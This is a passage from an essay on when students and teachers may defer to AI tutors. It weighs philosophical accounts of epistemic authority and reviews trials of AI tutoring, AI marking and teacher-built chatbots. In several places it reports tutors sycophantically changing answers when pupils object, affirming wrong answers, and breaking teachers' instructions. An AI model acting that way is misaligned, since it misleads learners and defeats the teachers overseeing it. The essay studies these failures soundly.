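Lackey rejects preemption and prefers to treat experts as advisers. One of her objections is that preemption would leave people with no grounds for rejecting an authority's outrageous claims. For example, a churchgoer has decided that her pastor is an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has plenty of evidence against this, but she can't use it if his word replaces all her evidence on the topic.

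Grundmann's list of similar cases includes a calculator that displays 2 + 2 = 5. Someone who weighs all the evidence can easily handle a tutor that makes the same mistake. On sums this simple, the pupil may be right 999 times in 1,000. Even if the tutor is right 99% of the time, it is right in only about 9% of the cases where they disagree.

The total evidence view also affects how confident the pupil should be when her own answer is less certain. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's argument that a person's own good reason and an authority's agreement can together support a belief better than the authority's word alone. Likewise, in the pupil's case, when she and the tutor agree, they are right on 570 of 590 questions, or about 97%. When they disagree, the tutor is right 93% of the time. A pupil who strictly replaced her own reasons with the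 tutor's word would be 95% confident in both cases.

This small advantage depends on her errors being independent of the tutor's. If she disagrees with the tutor just as often when it is right as when it is wrong, her disagreement is no evidence, and the tutor is still 95% likely to be right. With these figures, that would happen if she got right only 39% of the questions the tutor gets wrong, instead of 60%. That is quite plausible, because questions that a good tutor gets wrong are probably harder than average for her too.

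Jäger adds that schoolteachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasons went wrong, rather than discard those reasons and adopt the teacher's view. The pupil's examples are correct but incomplete, and a good teacher would ask her what kind of numbers she had left out.

### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the total evidence view to AI systems. He accepts that some are reliable enough to count as authorities, but thinks preemption is riskier with them than with people. Because these systems succeed so often, users may assume that the systems have already considered everything. Many systems also give an answer without the reasons behind it, so a user who drops her own reasons has nothing to replace them with. This second worry applies more to software that labels medical scans than to a tutor that explains its steps,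 although a tutor's explanation can be fluent but wrong.

Lange thinks a user should normally defer to a system that has proved more reliable than she is. He gives four grounds for withholding or revisiting that deference:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
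4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A novice can recognize the first ground only in obvious cases. The pupil would notice if she were asking a mathematics tutor about the causes of a war, but she is unlikely to know whether anyone has tested the tutor on true-or-false statements about squares. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with human experts. An expert's expertise covers a broad field, but their authority on a particular question depends on whether their belief about that question is well founded.

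A pupil can notice the tutor's recurring errors more easily if she has been comparing its answers with a key. She may also find signs of bias, such as the tutor changing its answer whenever she objects. On a new topic with no key, however, she can conclude very little from knowing of no errors.

A student can easily see that another source disagrees with the tutor, but she then has to judge whether that source is comparably reliable. Her teacher is, unlike a classmate who is guessing. A second chatbot of similar accuracy is too, so if it disagrees with the tutor, she should suspend judgment until she can ask someone else.

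The fourth ground is harder to apply to evidence about the subject itself. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. He carefully calculated an altitude of 9,500 feet over one point and a route from there. Without giving a reason, his instructor said that 5,500 feet was enough, told him to take a different route, and took off. Bocheński followed him. He couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons and found them weak, or had never thought of them.

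The pupil's two examples probably give the tutor no new information, since its training text contains many squares of positive numbers. But she may have information about the worksheet that the tutor lacks. If her photograph cut off the words "for positive numbers a and b," the tutor answered a different question, and the full statement is true. She can notice the missing line without knowing any more algebra.

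Lange suggests that a user with such evidence can give it to the AI and ask for an updated answer. A pupil can do this in seconds, while Bocheński's instructor was already in the air. To avoid a sycophantic reply, she should ask in a new conversation without saying which answer she prefers.

Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily qualify for deference. A system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when one of the four grounds applies. He is mainly concerned with fields like medicine and finance, where mistakes can do serious harm. A general-purpose chatbot used for homework would often fail the last two requirements even if it got nearly every question right. These requirements seem too strict for a worksheet that a teacher will mark the next day, but not for material a student is memorizing for an exam.

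### Why novices may weigh badly

Preemptionists reply that a novice who weighs her own reasons will often reach a worse answer. Grundmann describes a student on an introductory logic course who is sure an argument is invalid. His instructor says it is valid but has no time to explain. Grundmann thinks the student should accept this, even if it still seems wrong to him.

He describes three mistakes a novice might make if she keeps using her own reasons. She might count evidence the expert has already taken into account, use evidence the expert would know to be false or irrelevant, or give good evidence the wrong weight. The pupil would make the first mistake if she treated her two examples as a new objection to the tutor's answer.

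Looking for exceptions can go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, a pupil who recognized all 100 unusual questions would gain ten right answers by keeping her own. But if she also mistook 25 of the 900 standard questions (less than 3%) for unusual ones and kept her own answers there, she would lose ten, canceling out the benefit. The students in Yi and colleagues' study, who rejected more of GPT-4o's correct answers as the game theory problems got harder, would probably have done worse.

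This is a good reason to prefer exceptions that a student can recognize without knowing the subject, and Grundmann's version of preemption allows for these. On his view, an expert's word replaces only a layperson's reasons from within the expert's field. She may still use what she knows about other experts' opinions, logical contradictions and facts from other fields. If a tutor answers "false" in its first line and "true" in its last, a pupil can see that something is wrong without knowing any algebra. She may also use her own reasons from within the field if she has grounds to think the expert doesn't share them, or if more than one answer could be equally rational, as would be the case with much essay advice.

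Grundmann and Lange therefore give a student much the same advice in practice. Both would let her object that a line was missing from the photograph or that her teacher disagreed. Grundmann's view depends more on the assumption that the authority has weighed all the relevant evidence correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a physicist discussing a pupil's everyday experience of time, one of his examples, but less safe for a language model, which may miss a sentence even when given the whole worksheet.

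### Whether an AI tutor can be an authority

Other philosophers doubt that an AI system can have the kind of authority that preemption requires. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise involves understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, the paper holds that AI systems, including large language models, can have only weak authority in certain contexts.

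They think a person and an AI system can together form a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority, provided the person makes the system part of her own thinking. A mathematics teacher who uses an AI tutor to draft explanations and corrects them might qualify. The pupil probably wouldn't, because she doesn't yet understand enough algebra to direct the system or notice when it goes wrong.

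Zagzebski's own account counts more things as authorities. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that she allows an object or even a strategy to be one. Majszak and Sartori (2026) similarly argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI system could be a source of authority and trust without being an expert.

The disagreement calculation uses only how often the tutor and the pupil are correct, so this dispute doesn't affect it. A tutor with no understanding could still be right in 93% of their disagreements. But the dispute does matter for Keren's version of preemption, which requires the authority to have good reasons of its own. If a language model has none, its answer can be strong evidence for the pupil without replacing her other reasons, and she would have to weigh it alongside them, much as the total evidence view recommends.

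### "But my textbook says otherwise"

Now suppose the pupil finds a boxed rule in her textbook that if a > b, then a² > b². This is a much better objection than her own two examples. Grundmann counts what people have learned from textbooks as evidence of what experts generally think, and an individual expert's word doesn't replace that evidence. For Lange, a textbook that experts have written and checked could be a comparable authority that disagrees with the tutor. So preemption doesn't require her to ignore the book.

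How much the book should count depends partly on how well the pupil reads it. If a textbook is right about 99% of the rules it prints and the tutor is right 95% of the time, the textbook is right in about 84% of conflicts between them, assuming independent errors. But the pupil has to find the relevant rule and apply it correctly. If she gets the right answer from the book only 80% of the time, the tutor is right in about 83% of conflicts with her reading of it. Grundmann's worry about novices applies here too. For example, the box might appear under the heading "Squaring positive numbers," in which case the book and the tutor don't disagree.

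She also shouldn't count her answer and the textbook as two pieces of evidence if she wrote "true" because she remembered the rule in the box. If she reached her answer without relying on the textbook, it adds a little support.

On Ferrario and colleagues' view, the pupil has a reason to take the textbook seriously. Neither the book nor the tutor understands algebra, but the book's authors do, so they can be authorities in the full sense. Someone is also answerable for the rule in the book. But this doesn't make the book more likely to be right about her question, since its authors may have been writing about a different one. Her teacher is the best person to ask, and can read the book, the worksheet and the tutor's message.

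In some conflicts, she should follow the book even if the tutor hasn't made a mistake. Some textbooks define a trapezium as a shape with exactly one pair of parallel sides, while others require at least one pair. A parallelogram is a trapezium only under the second definition. If the tutor uses one definition and her course uses the other, she should use the course's in her homework, because her teacher will mark by it.

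In the squares example, she can photograph the page, including the heading, and ask the tutor whether the rule applies to the statement on her worksheet. If the tutor only apologizes and changes its answer to "true," she still doesn't know which answer is right. A better reply would point out the heading and suggest trying a = 1 and b = −2. She can then see that 1 is greater than −2, but 1² is 1, which is less than (−2)², or 4. This counterexample proves the statement false, so she doesn't have to choose between trusting the tutor and trusting the book. If the tutor offers nothing she can check, she can write "false" with a question mark beside it and take the textbook to her teacher in the morning.

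## Right answers without understanding: trials of AI help in courses

Suppose the pupil takes the tutor's word and writes "false" beside the statement that if a > b, then a² > b². Her answer is right, and the tutor's record gives her good grounds for believing it. A classmate also writes "false," but only after trying 1 and −2 and noticing that squaring removes the minus sign. The next worksheet asks the same question about cubes. The classmate can work out that cubing keeps the minus sign, so the order doesn't change and the statement is true. The pupil has only her earlier answer to go on, which would lead her to write "false" again.

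The classmate, unlike the pupil, understands why the statement about squares is false, well enough to explain it and apply it to a new case. Philosophers such as Catherine Elgin and Duncan Pritchard count understanding among the fundamental aims of education. If they are right, a pupil can be fully justified in believing a tutor's answer and still fail at what she is there to do. A patient who defers to her doctor about a drug mainly wants to get well, which she can do without knowing any pharmacology. But the pupil has little use for the fact that one statement on a worksheet is false, because her teacher set the question so that she would find out why it is false.

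### What a good teacher does

Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, asks whether ChatGPT is, or could become, a good teacher. She assumes that understanding something depends on how well a person's beliefs fit together, as well as on having a correct explanation. A pupil might recite the tutor's counterexample and still assume, in every other problem, that bigger numbers have bigger squares. If a correct explanation were enough for understanding, she thinks the answer to her question would be trivial, because an accurate chatbot can supply one.

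Malfatti thinks a teacher can be good without being sincere. She borrows Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because she considers it her duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. Malfatti calls this attachment to the evidence intellectual honesty. Her view helps the case for AI tutors, since a system with no beliefs can't be sincere but might still give answers that follow the evidence.

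A good teacher also needs what Malfatti calls epistemic empathy, the ability to see things from a student's point of view without adopting it. In her example, a student on a school trip sees flamingos at Lake Constance and guesses that they escaped from a zoo. The teacher realizes that the student thinks the lake is too cold for wild flamingos, so she points out that it is mid-November and they are all in shirts. She also reminds the student of the green parrots they saw at school the week before. The student can now connect the birds, the weather and what she has learned about climate change.

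The last quality is epistemic care, a concern for the student's intellectual good that can mean refusing what the student asks for. Malfatti imagines someone who memorizes isolated facts only to win the local pub quiz. A caring teacher would try to interest him in something better, or set an exam he couldn't pass by memorizing.

Malfatti tried some of this on ChatGPT 4.0. When she mentioned the flamingos, it suggested that they had strayed while migrating, escaped or been set free, and told her whom to ask. When she wrote that the Earth was flat, it disagreed and encouraged her to examine the evidence. She then asked for help convincing her friends, and it listed some flat-Earth arguments but insisted that the evidence was against them. She concludes that ChatGPT sometimes behaves just as an empathetic and caring teacher would, but that it can't care. Caring requires acting because the student's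 good matters, and she thinks a program that predicts text will never have that motive.

Malfatti's tests show that ChatGPT's replies were sensible, but not that anyone understood more after reading them. The flamingo reply also did less than the teacher in her example, because it didn't connect the birds with anything the user already knew. She grants that the replies suited types of average users, and expects a version with more information about each user to do better.

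She thinks motives matter partly because a teacher who cares will help students more dependably than one who acts only for pay. With an AI tutor, we can test dependability directly. A school could check whether the tutor still withholds an answer after a pupil has demanded it several times, and repeat the check after each update. A tutor could pass these tests without caring about anyone, though a company that wants satisfied users has some reason to let its tutor give in.

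### Who answers for the tutor's mistakes

Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, argue that generative AI can't be a tutor. They begin with Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that written words can't defend themselves against readers who misunderstand or abuse them. Universities address this by attaching authors' names to texts, so that readers know who should defend them, and by training students to assess work in their field. Nobody is responsible for defending an AI tutor's message in the way an author is responsible for defending a book.

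On their account, someone who tells you something commits herself to giving reasons for it if you ask. Only an agent whom others can hold responsible can make that commitment. A machine is not such an agent, so it can't give testimony, even if its output is mostly true. When students treat that output as a report about the world, a "testimony gap" opens, because it is unclear which human should answer for the mistakes.

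An AI tutor will give reasons when a pupil asks for them, and they may be good, but it faces no consequences if they are bad. Flenady and Sparrow think teaching depends on students and teachers holding each other to account, so they object to calling these systems "tutors" or "collaborators".

A common response is to make students responsible for checking what the AI tells them. Flenady and Sparrow call this perverse because it makes students solely responsible for claims they can't yet properly assess. The experiments with planted errors support this objection. Most learners in Li and colleagues' statistics study missed the chatbot's errors even with a textbook to hand. Making such learners responsible for accuracy means that they lose marks for errors, but it doesn't help them find the errors.

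A more careful proposal is for teachers to train students to judge AI output by the standards of their discipline. Flenady and Sparrow praise the aim but doubt the training will work if AI replaces much of students' contact with teachers. They think students come to care about a discipline's standards through people who hold them to those standards. They support their prediction mostly with research on student engagement. The prediction is more worrying for courses that AI largely teaches and marks than for courses where students still see their teacher regularly. Flenady and Sparrow consider a ban neither possible nor desirable.

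Their argument is stronger as a demand on institutions than as advice to pupils about what to believe. People are justified in relying on a calculator because others have tested it, even though it can't be held responsible for its mistakes either. A school that chooses an AI tutor could take on some of the missing responsibility by testing the tutor, correcting its errors and giving pupils a person to complain to.

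### Seeing the point for oneself

An explanation can also help a student who has no reason to trust its source. Once the pupil has squared 1 and −2 herself, her belief doesn't depend on the tutor's record or motives, or on whether anyone is accountable for it. The same suggestion from a classmate who was guessing would have worked just as well. Even a bad explanation can prompt a student to think. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, learners whose feedback was always wrong still gained more than learners who got none.

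This is a good reply to Flenady and Sparrow as long as the student does the thinking. But a student can easily read a clear explanation, feel she understands it, and then be unable to do the next problem. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested how much explanations helped 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem.

The participants practised on three similar problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length x has a 10-foot gap for a gate. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of feedback, which came only after the person had tried the problem. One group saw only the correct equation. Another also got a general explanation and a diagram. A third got all of these and, after an error, two or three sentences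 from Gemini 3.5 Flash about what they had done wrong. The fourth group chatted with the same model, which had instructions to withhold the answer and ask guiding questions. Everyone then took a test without help.

| Feedback after each attempt | Score on harder versions of the practised problems | Score on a problem combining several skills | How helpful participants found the feedback (out of 6) | Minutes spent practising |
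|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 46% | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Answer and general explanation | 48% | 41% | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Answer, general explanation and comment on the error | 42% | 36% | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Guiding questions | 54% | 42% | 5.0 | 13.3 |

The differences in scores between people who saw the correct answer explained and people who saw only the answer could easily be due to chance. People did find feedback more helpful when it explained more. Those who read comments on their own errors scored about the same as those who saw only the answer, but rated the feedback more than half a point higher. A student's feeling that a tutor has explained something well is therefore weak evidence that she has learned it.

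Asher and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to use an explanation, and may learn as much by comparing their own equation with the right one. If so, deferring can help a student learn, since the participants took the correct equation on trust and could use it to find their mistakes. But the study can't show how much this helped, because no group practised without feedback.

People who got guiding questions scored nine percentage points higher on harder versions of the practised problems than the average of the two groups that only read explanations. That difference, 0.24 standard deviations, would place an average participant above about 59% of the comparison group. The result was barely statistically significant, and people who got guiding questions had no advantage on the other test problems. The chats also took nearly twice as long, so extra practice might have helped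 just as much.

In one chat, a participant left out a whole side of the dog yard because of the gate. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then whether the gate took up the entire side or only ten feet of it. The participant then wrote the correct equation. Participants corrected 64% of their errors in this way. They still relied on the tutor to confirm the result, but they had worked out the equation themselves. The tutor had the correct answer in its instructions, so this experiment doesn't show how well it would guide a student through a problem it had to solve first.

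### Better practice, worse tests

Participants in that experiment had to attempt each problem before getting help, which a student using a chatbot at home does not have to do. In 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment without this rule in a Turkish high school, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes.

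Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only books and notes, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and avoided the loss on the exam. But as Asher and colleagues note, students who used it learned no more than those with only books and notes.

The plain chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time. Current models seldom get ordinary school mathematics wrong, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. But a more accurate chatbot might have done just as much harm, because students who copied its answers would have scored even higher in practice without doing any more mathematics. The experiment can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the copying, because the version that gave hints also had the correct solutions in its instructions.

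*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to October 2025, also found that students did better while they had AI but had mixed results when they worked without it. Only 20 of the more than 800 papers gave strong evidence about cause and effect, and many of the studies were short experiments with adults.

More recent trials are less discouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with ordinary AI tools. Those who had used the tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI, but a week later they wrote more relevant and better-styled essays without it. This delayed gain was larger among students who had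 used AI to explain concepts, but those students chose how to use it and may have differed from the others to begin with.

Many students don't use a tutor that way, even one built for it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly assigned pupils used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set to coach them rather than give answers. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as other research has found for Khan Academy practice without the AI. Asher and colleagues point out that pupils consulted Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

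An AI system can also help without explaining anything. Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a later project by Bastani's group, which used students' chatbot conversations and attempted solutions to decide whether their next problem should be harder. Students with this personalized sequence scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. They could benefit from a well-chosen problem without believing anything the system told them. In the supervised LearnLM trial, pupils also did slightly better on the first question of the next topic after a chat that consisted mostly of questions.

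### A course tutor that few students used

The largest university trial so far seems to show that an AI tutor did serious harm. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would have an AI tutor on their course websites. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and used materials the instructor had selected.

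Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Access also lowered participation in the course's online system (such as discussion posts, assignments and quizzes) by 0.90 standard deviations.

A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all the courses, including those matched only with similar ones, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for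 feedback on a student's own work.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, explains why the trial doesn't show that getting answers from the tutor led students to stop doing the coursework and learn less. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those used it just once. Bartanen thinks that such large effects from so little use are not believable. The tutor also gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term with the setting that guides students towards an answer.

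A rough calculation supports him. If the whole loss of 0.37 standard deviations had come from the 15% who used the tutor, they would have lost an average of about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. The same calculation for participation gives a loss of six standard deviations per user. The share of users may have been different in the sections behind these estimates, but it would have to be several times higher for losses of this size to be plausible.

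According to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the findings held even for students who had access to the tutor but never used it. Their grades can't have fallen because they believed its answers. Perhaps instructors with the tutor changed how they taught or how much they put online. With only 30 instructors, those who got the tutor may also, by chance, have been stricter markers or relied less on online activities. Students in either group could use other chatbots, so the trial didn't compare students who had AI with those who had none.

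The trial measured the effect of having access to the tutor, not of deferring to it. To measure the effect of deference, researchers would need to identify which answers students took from the tutor without checking, and then test those students on the same material without it. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who co-wrote the paper, told Inside Higher Ed, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has held off on offering the tutor to the whole campus.

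Liu also led a study with a more hopeful result, which Barshay (2026) compares with the Maryland trial in *Same researcher, opposite results*. An Arizona school district gave 6,000 middle schoolers access to Goblins, a mathematics site whose AI tutor helps through text, speech and a virtual whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

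These gains were only correlated with using Goblins. Pupils who solve two extra problems every week may be keener on mathematics, and might have scored just as well without it. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Maryland study compared classes with and without access to a tool, while the Goblins study compared pupils who used a tool more with pupils who used it less. Use of the tools also differed, since teachers assigned the Goblins problems and half the pupils reached two a week, whereas most Maryland students ignored the link on their course page.

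UMass Amherst describes a comparison of two sections of an economics course, with 57 students in all. One section was encouraged to use tools such as ChatGPT, with guidance, and the other could not use AI. Students in the AI section were more engaged and confident, but their exam scores were no better. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect on scores.

### What a student can take on trust

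None of these trials shows that students should work everything out for themselves. Some things can't be worked out, such as the convention that the symbol √9 means 3 and not −3. Mathematicians settled that by agreement, so a pupil can't discover it by thinking about numbers. She loses no understanding by taking a convention like this from a reliable tutor.

Students can't deduce many of the facts they need. A history student, for example, has to know the date of a treaty before she can think about what the treaty caused. Getting the date from the tutor leaves her more time to think about those effects. But if she also copies the tutor's account of the effects into her essay, she has skipped the thinking that the essay was for.

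Students can also usefully defer to the tutor when they check finished work. If a pupil solves an inequality and learns from the tutor that her answer is wrong, she defers to it about the answer but still has to find her mistake. This only works if she tries the problem first, because otherwise she may not find out which step she couldn't do on her own.

Whether deference replaces the work that produces understanding depends on the purpose of the exercise. A physics student studying pendulums can reasonably let the tutor solve an integral, because her course tests whether she can set up the problem and interpret the result. A calculus student who does the same has skipped the work she was assigned, though she is just as justified in believing the answer. Even if a pupil should let the tutor's answer replace her own reasons for belief, as the preemption view holds, she still has to go back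 to those reasons to learn from them.

A student can test whether she has understood an explanation by closing the chat and trying a problem the tutor hasn't solved for her. Rereading the explanation is a poor test, because explanations tend to feel helpful whether or not they are. The pupil who wrote "false" about squares could try the question about cubes. If she can explain why cubing keeps the numbers in order when squaring may not, she no longer needs to trust the tutor's answer about squares. Otherwise, she can go back to 1 and −2, cube both, and see what happens to the minus sign.

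## Teachers who rely on AI feedback and set up chatbots

A mathematics teacher can see for herself whether an AI tutor's answer about squares and cubes is right, so she doesn't have to take its word for it. Unlike a novice, she can also judge the tutor by comparing its answers with her own. Kitcher calls this direct calibration. In indirect calibration, a scientist judges a colleague by the views of other scientists whose authority he has already calibrated directly.

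Suppose the teacher asks a tutor 50 algebra questions and finds every answer correct. She has now calibrated it directly on algebra. Next term she has to cover some lessons on electric circuits, which she hasn't studied since school, so she can't judge the tutor's answers about them. She asks a physics teacher to mark those answers, because she has often worked with him and found his mathematics sound. That doesn't prove he understands circuits, but she can safely assume that a qualified physics teacher does. It would be much less safe to assume that a tutor is good at circuits because it is good at algebra.

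*Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning*, a case study of trainee mathematics teachers, similarly recommends that trainees check an AI's claims about the curriculum against an official source and justify its mathematical claims independently. It also recommends treating a model's check of its own work as provisional. Nobody has tested these recommendations yet.

Direct calibration fails where the teacher and the tutor share a mistaken belief. A teacher can also know her subject thoroughly but know little about the tool. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compares 171 ways of using AI to mark a computer vision exam taken by 570 university students. The best was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human markers differed from each other by 2.61. But when the researchers added a short instruction to be a strict grader, 14 of the 17 downloadable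 models were off by at least eight marks on average or stopped giving marks altogether. The failures came from two sentences about withholding credit, one of which was "never give partial credit." A lecturer might easily write that, and knowing computer vision would not help her foresee the effect. She could detect the problem by having the model re-mark a few scripts whenever she changes its instructions.

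### Feedback on a statistics exam

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 gave on a mock exam at the University of Munich. The 70 students were taking an introductory statistics course, most of them in their first term. They answered up to 38 exercises on an online platform, which sent GPT-4 each question along with the correct solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer. The author who marks the course's real exam read all the feedback, and a colleague checked the flagged pieces. They counted anything that might confuse or mislead a beginner as an error.

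About 7% of the feedback (167 pieces) contained an error, even though GPT-4 had the correct solutions. The error rate was 11% when the student's answer was wrong and less than 3% when it was right, so the students who most needed help were about four times as likely to get faulty feedback.

Two repeated mistakes accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. In an exercise on quartiles, GPT-4 used a table from earlier in the exam instead of the new one, which spoiled the feedback for almost half the students. In another exercise, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children.

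Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students will probably spot from explanations that are convincing but wrong. For example, ten students correctly answered that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income. GPT-4 told them they were wrong and that the answer was 30 cents, probably because the model solution gave "30 cents." Most students would see that the two answers are practically the same, but an unsure student might not. In eight other cases, GPT-4 gave a misleading explanation of ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as school grades). It confused them with nominal variables, whose categories have no order (such as eye colours). A student who has just been introduced to these terms has little reason to doubt a fluent explanation of them.

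The researchers sorted the errors by their own judgement and didn't test which ones students noticed. In a survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful, but they could have done so whether or not they noticed any errors.

A statistics lecturer would recognize the confusion about ordinal variables at once if she read it. But she probably turned to AI feedback because she didn't have time to write or read 2,389 comments. If she had read 20 of them at random, she would have had only about a 25% chance of seeing the quartile mistake. Reading five comments on the exercise where it occurred would have given her a 96% chance. She could read five comments on each of the 38 exercises by reading 190 in all, or 8% of the total.

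The study used an AI model from June 2023, and a current one would make far fewer of these mistakes. But a model solution that lists only one form of a correct answer could still lead to mistakes.

### Corrections that are true but don't help

Feedback on language is harder to check, because every sentence in it may be true and it may still fail the learner. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, present part of L2-Bench, a benchmark for AI systems used in language education. It assesses six aspects of feedback:

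- whether it identifies the error correctly
- whether it considers if the language suits the situation
- whether it suggests why the learner made the error
- whether it concentrates on what matters most
- whether it helps her do better next time
- whether it encourages her to monitor her own learning

Suppose a student whose first language is Mandarin writes "Yesterday she go to the market," and the tool replies that the past tense of "go" is "went." The student may already know that, and may have left the verb unchanged because Mandarin verbs don't change for tense and "yesterday" shows when it happened. If so, she will probably make the same mistake with the next verb. A teacher who checks only the comment's accuracy will approve it. The teacher would have to notice other unchanged verbs in the essay to see that the comment may have missed the cause of the mistake.

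In preliminary tests of leading models, Knight and colleagues observed several kinds of failure that they consider hard for learners, and often teachers, to detect. Some feedback corrected every small slip, and some gave corrections without reasons. Feedback could also address only grammar, which would miss the wrong tone of a grammatically flawless job application. Some feedback treated one variety of English as the only correct one, and some confidently gave a single diagnosis when several were plausible.

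The researchers don't report how often these failures occurred and didn't test whether teachers noticed them. A teacher would surely notice an essay covered in corrections, but she seems more likely to miss a confidently stated wrong diagnosis, especially if the correction that goes with it is right.

### What teachers' own chatbots got wrong

A teacher who sets up a chatbot for her class usually can't approve its messages before students see them, so she relies on the model to follow her written instructions. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works, using 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that 85 college and university educators had built during an online course about AI. (This is Ziqi Liu, not the Liu who led the Maryland trial.) Most of the chatbots ran on Claude models.

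The researchers analysed the 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 of these chatbots. They defined 29 types of failure and used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for them, after confirming on 45 conversations that its labels closely matched the ones two researchers had agreed on. Six types occurred in more than 10% of conversations.

| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
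| Skipping a step that the teacher's instructions required | 53.8% |
| Not explaining at the start what the chatbot could do | 33.4% |
| Giving too much information at once | 27.1% |
| Asking several questions at once, most of which went unanswered | 21.1% |
| Doing something the instructions forbade | 16.6% |
| Giving incorrect content | 10.1% |

The 10.1% is a share of conversations, not messages. The chatbots sent roughly half of the 10,461 messages, so if each conversation in that 10.1% contained just one wrong message, fewer than 2% of the chatbots' messages were wrong.

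Two rarer failures matter more to a student who defers. A chatbot may miss or affirm a wrong answer, for example by replying "Exactly right" to a student who writes that 7 × 8 = 54. It may also reject a right answer, such as a valid proof that differs from the model solution. Each failure occurred in no more than 10% of conversations, but many conversations gave the chatbot no chance to make either mistake. More than a third of the 35 chatbots mainly provided information, such as due dates. If students gave a wrong answer in 10 of every 100 conversations and the chatbot affirmed it in 2 of those 100, the chatbot would have affirmed one wrong answer in five.

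A chatbot can also fail to follow its instructions while giving correct answers. One AI physics tutor, which was supposed to guide students through problems step by step, gave the answer too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations. A teacher who checked only whether its physics was correct might have missed this.

Educators tested their chatbots, but usually briefly. Their median conversation with their own chatbots lasted 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for the intended users. Someone who knows the subject may need less time to judge a reply, but she also tends to ask clear questions and give sensible answers. She may therefore never see how the chatbot responds to a confused student who insists on a wrong answer.

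Liu and colleagues then tried to fix the six most common failures without changing the teachers' own instructions. They added an opening message about the chatbot's role and standard instructions for each failure, such as to ask for only one thing at a time. They also had the model extract a list of what the teacher expected students to do, which it could consult throughout the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 200 college students to use one of ten chatbots with or without these additions.

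With the additions, the average number of these six failures per conversation fell from 1.4 to 0.5, and the share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10% to 2%. The chatbots still skipped required steps in 32% of conversations, down from 44%, and they gave answers too early somewhat more often (10%, up from 6%). The students were paid to play a role and had no coursework of their own at stake, and the researchers didn't measure learning. But the additions are mostly text, so a teacher could easily try similar ones.

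### When the suggested mark is wrong

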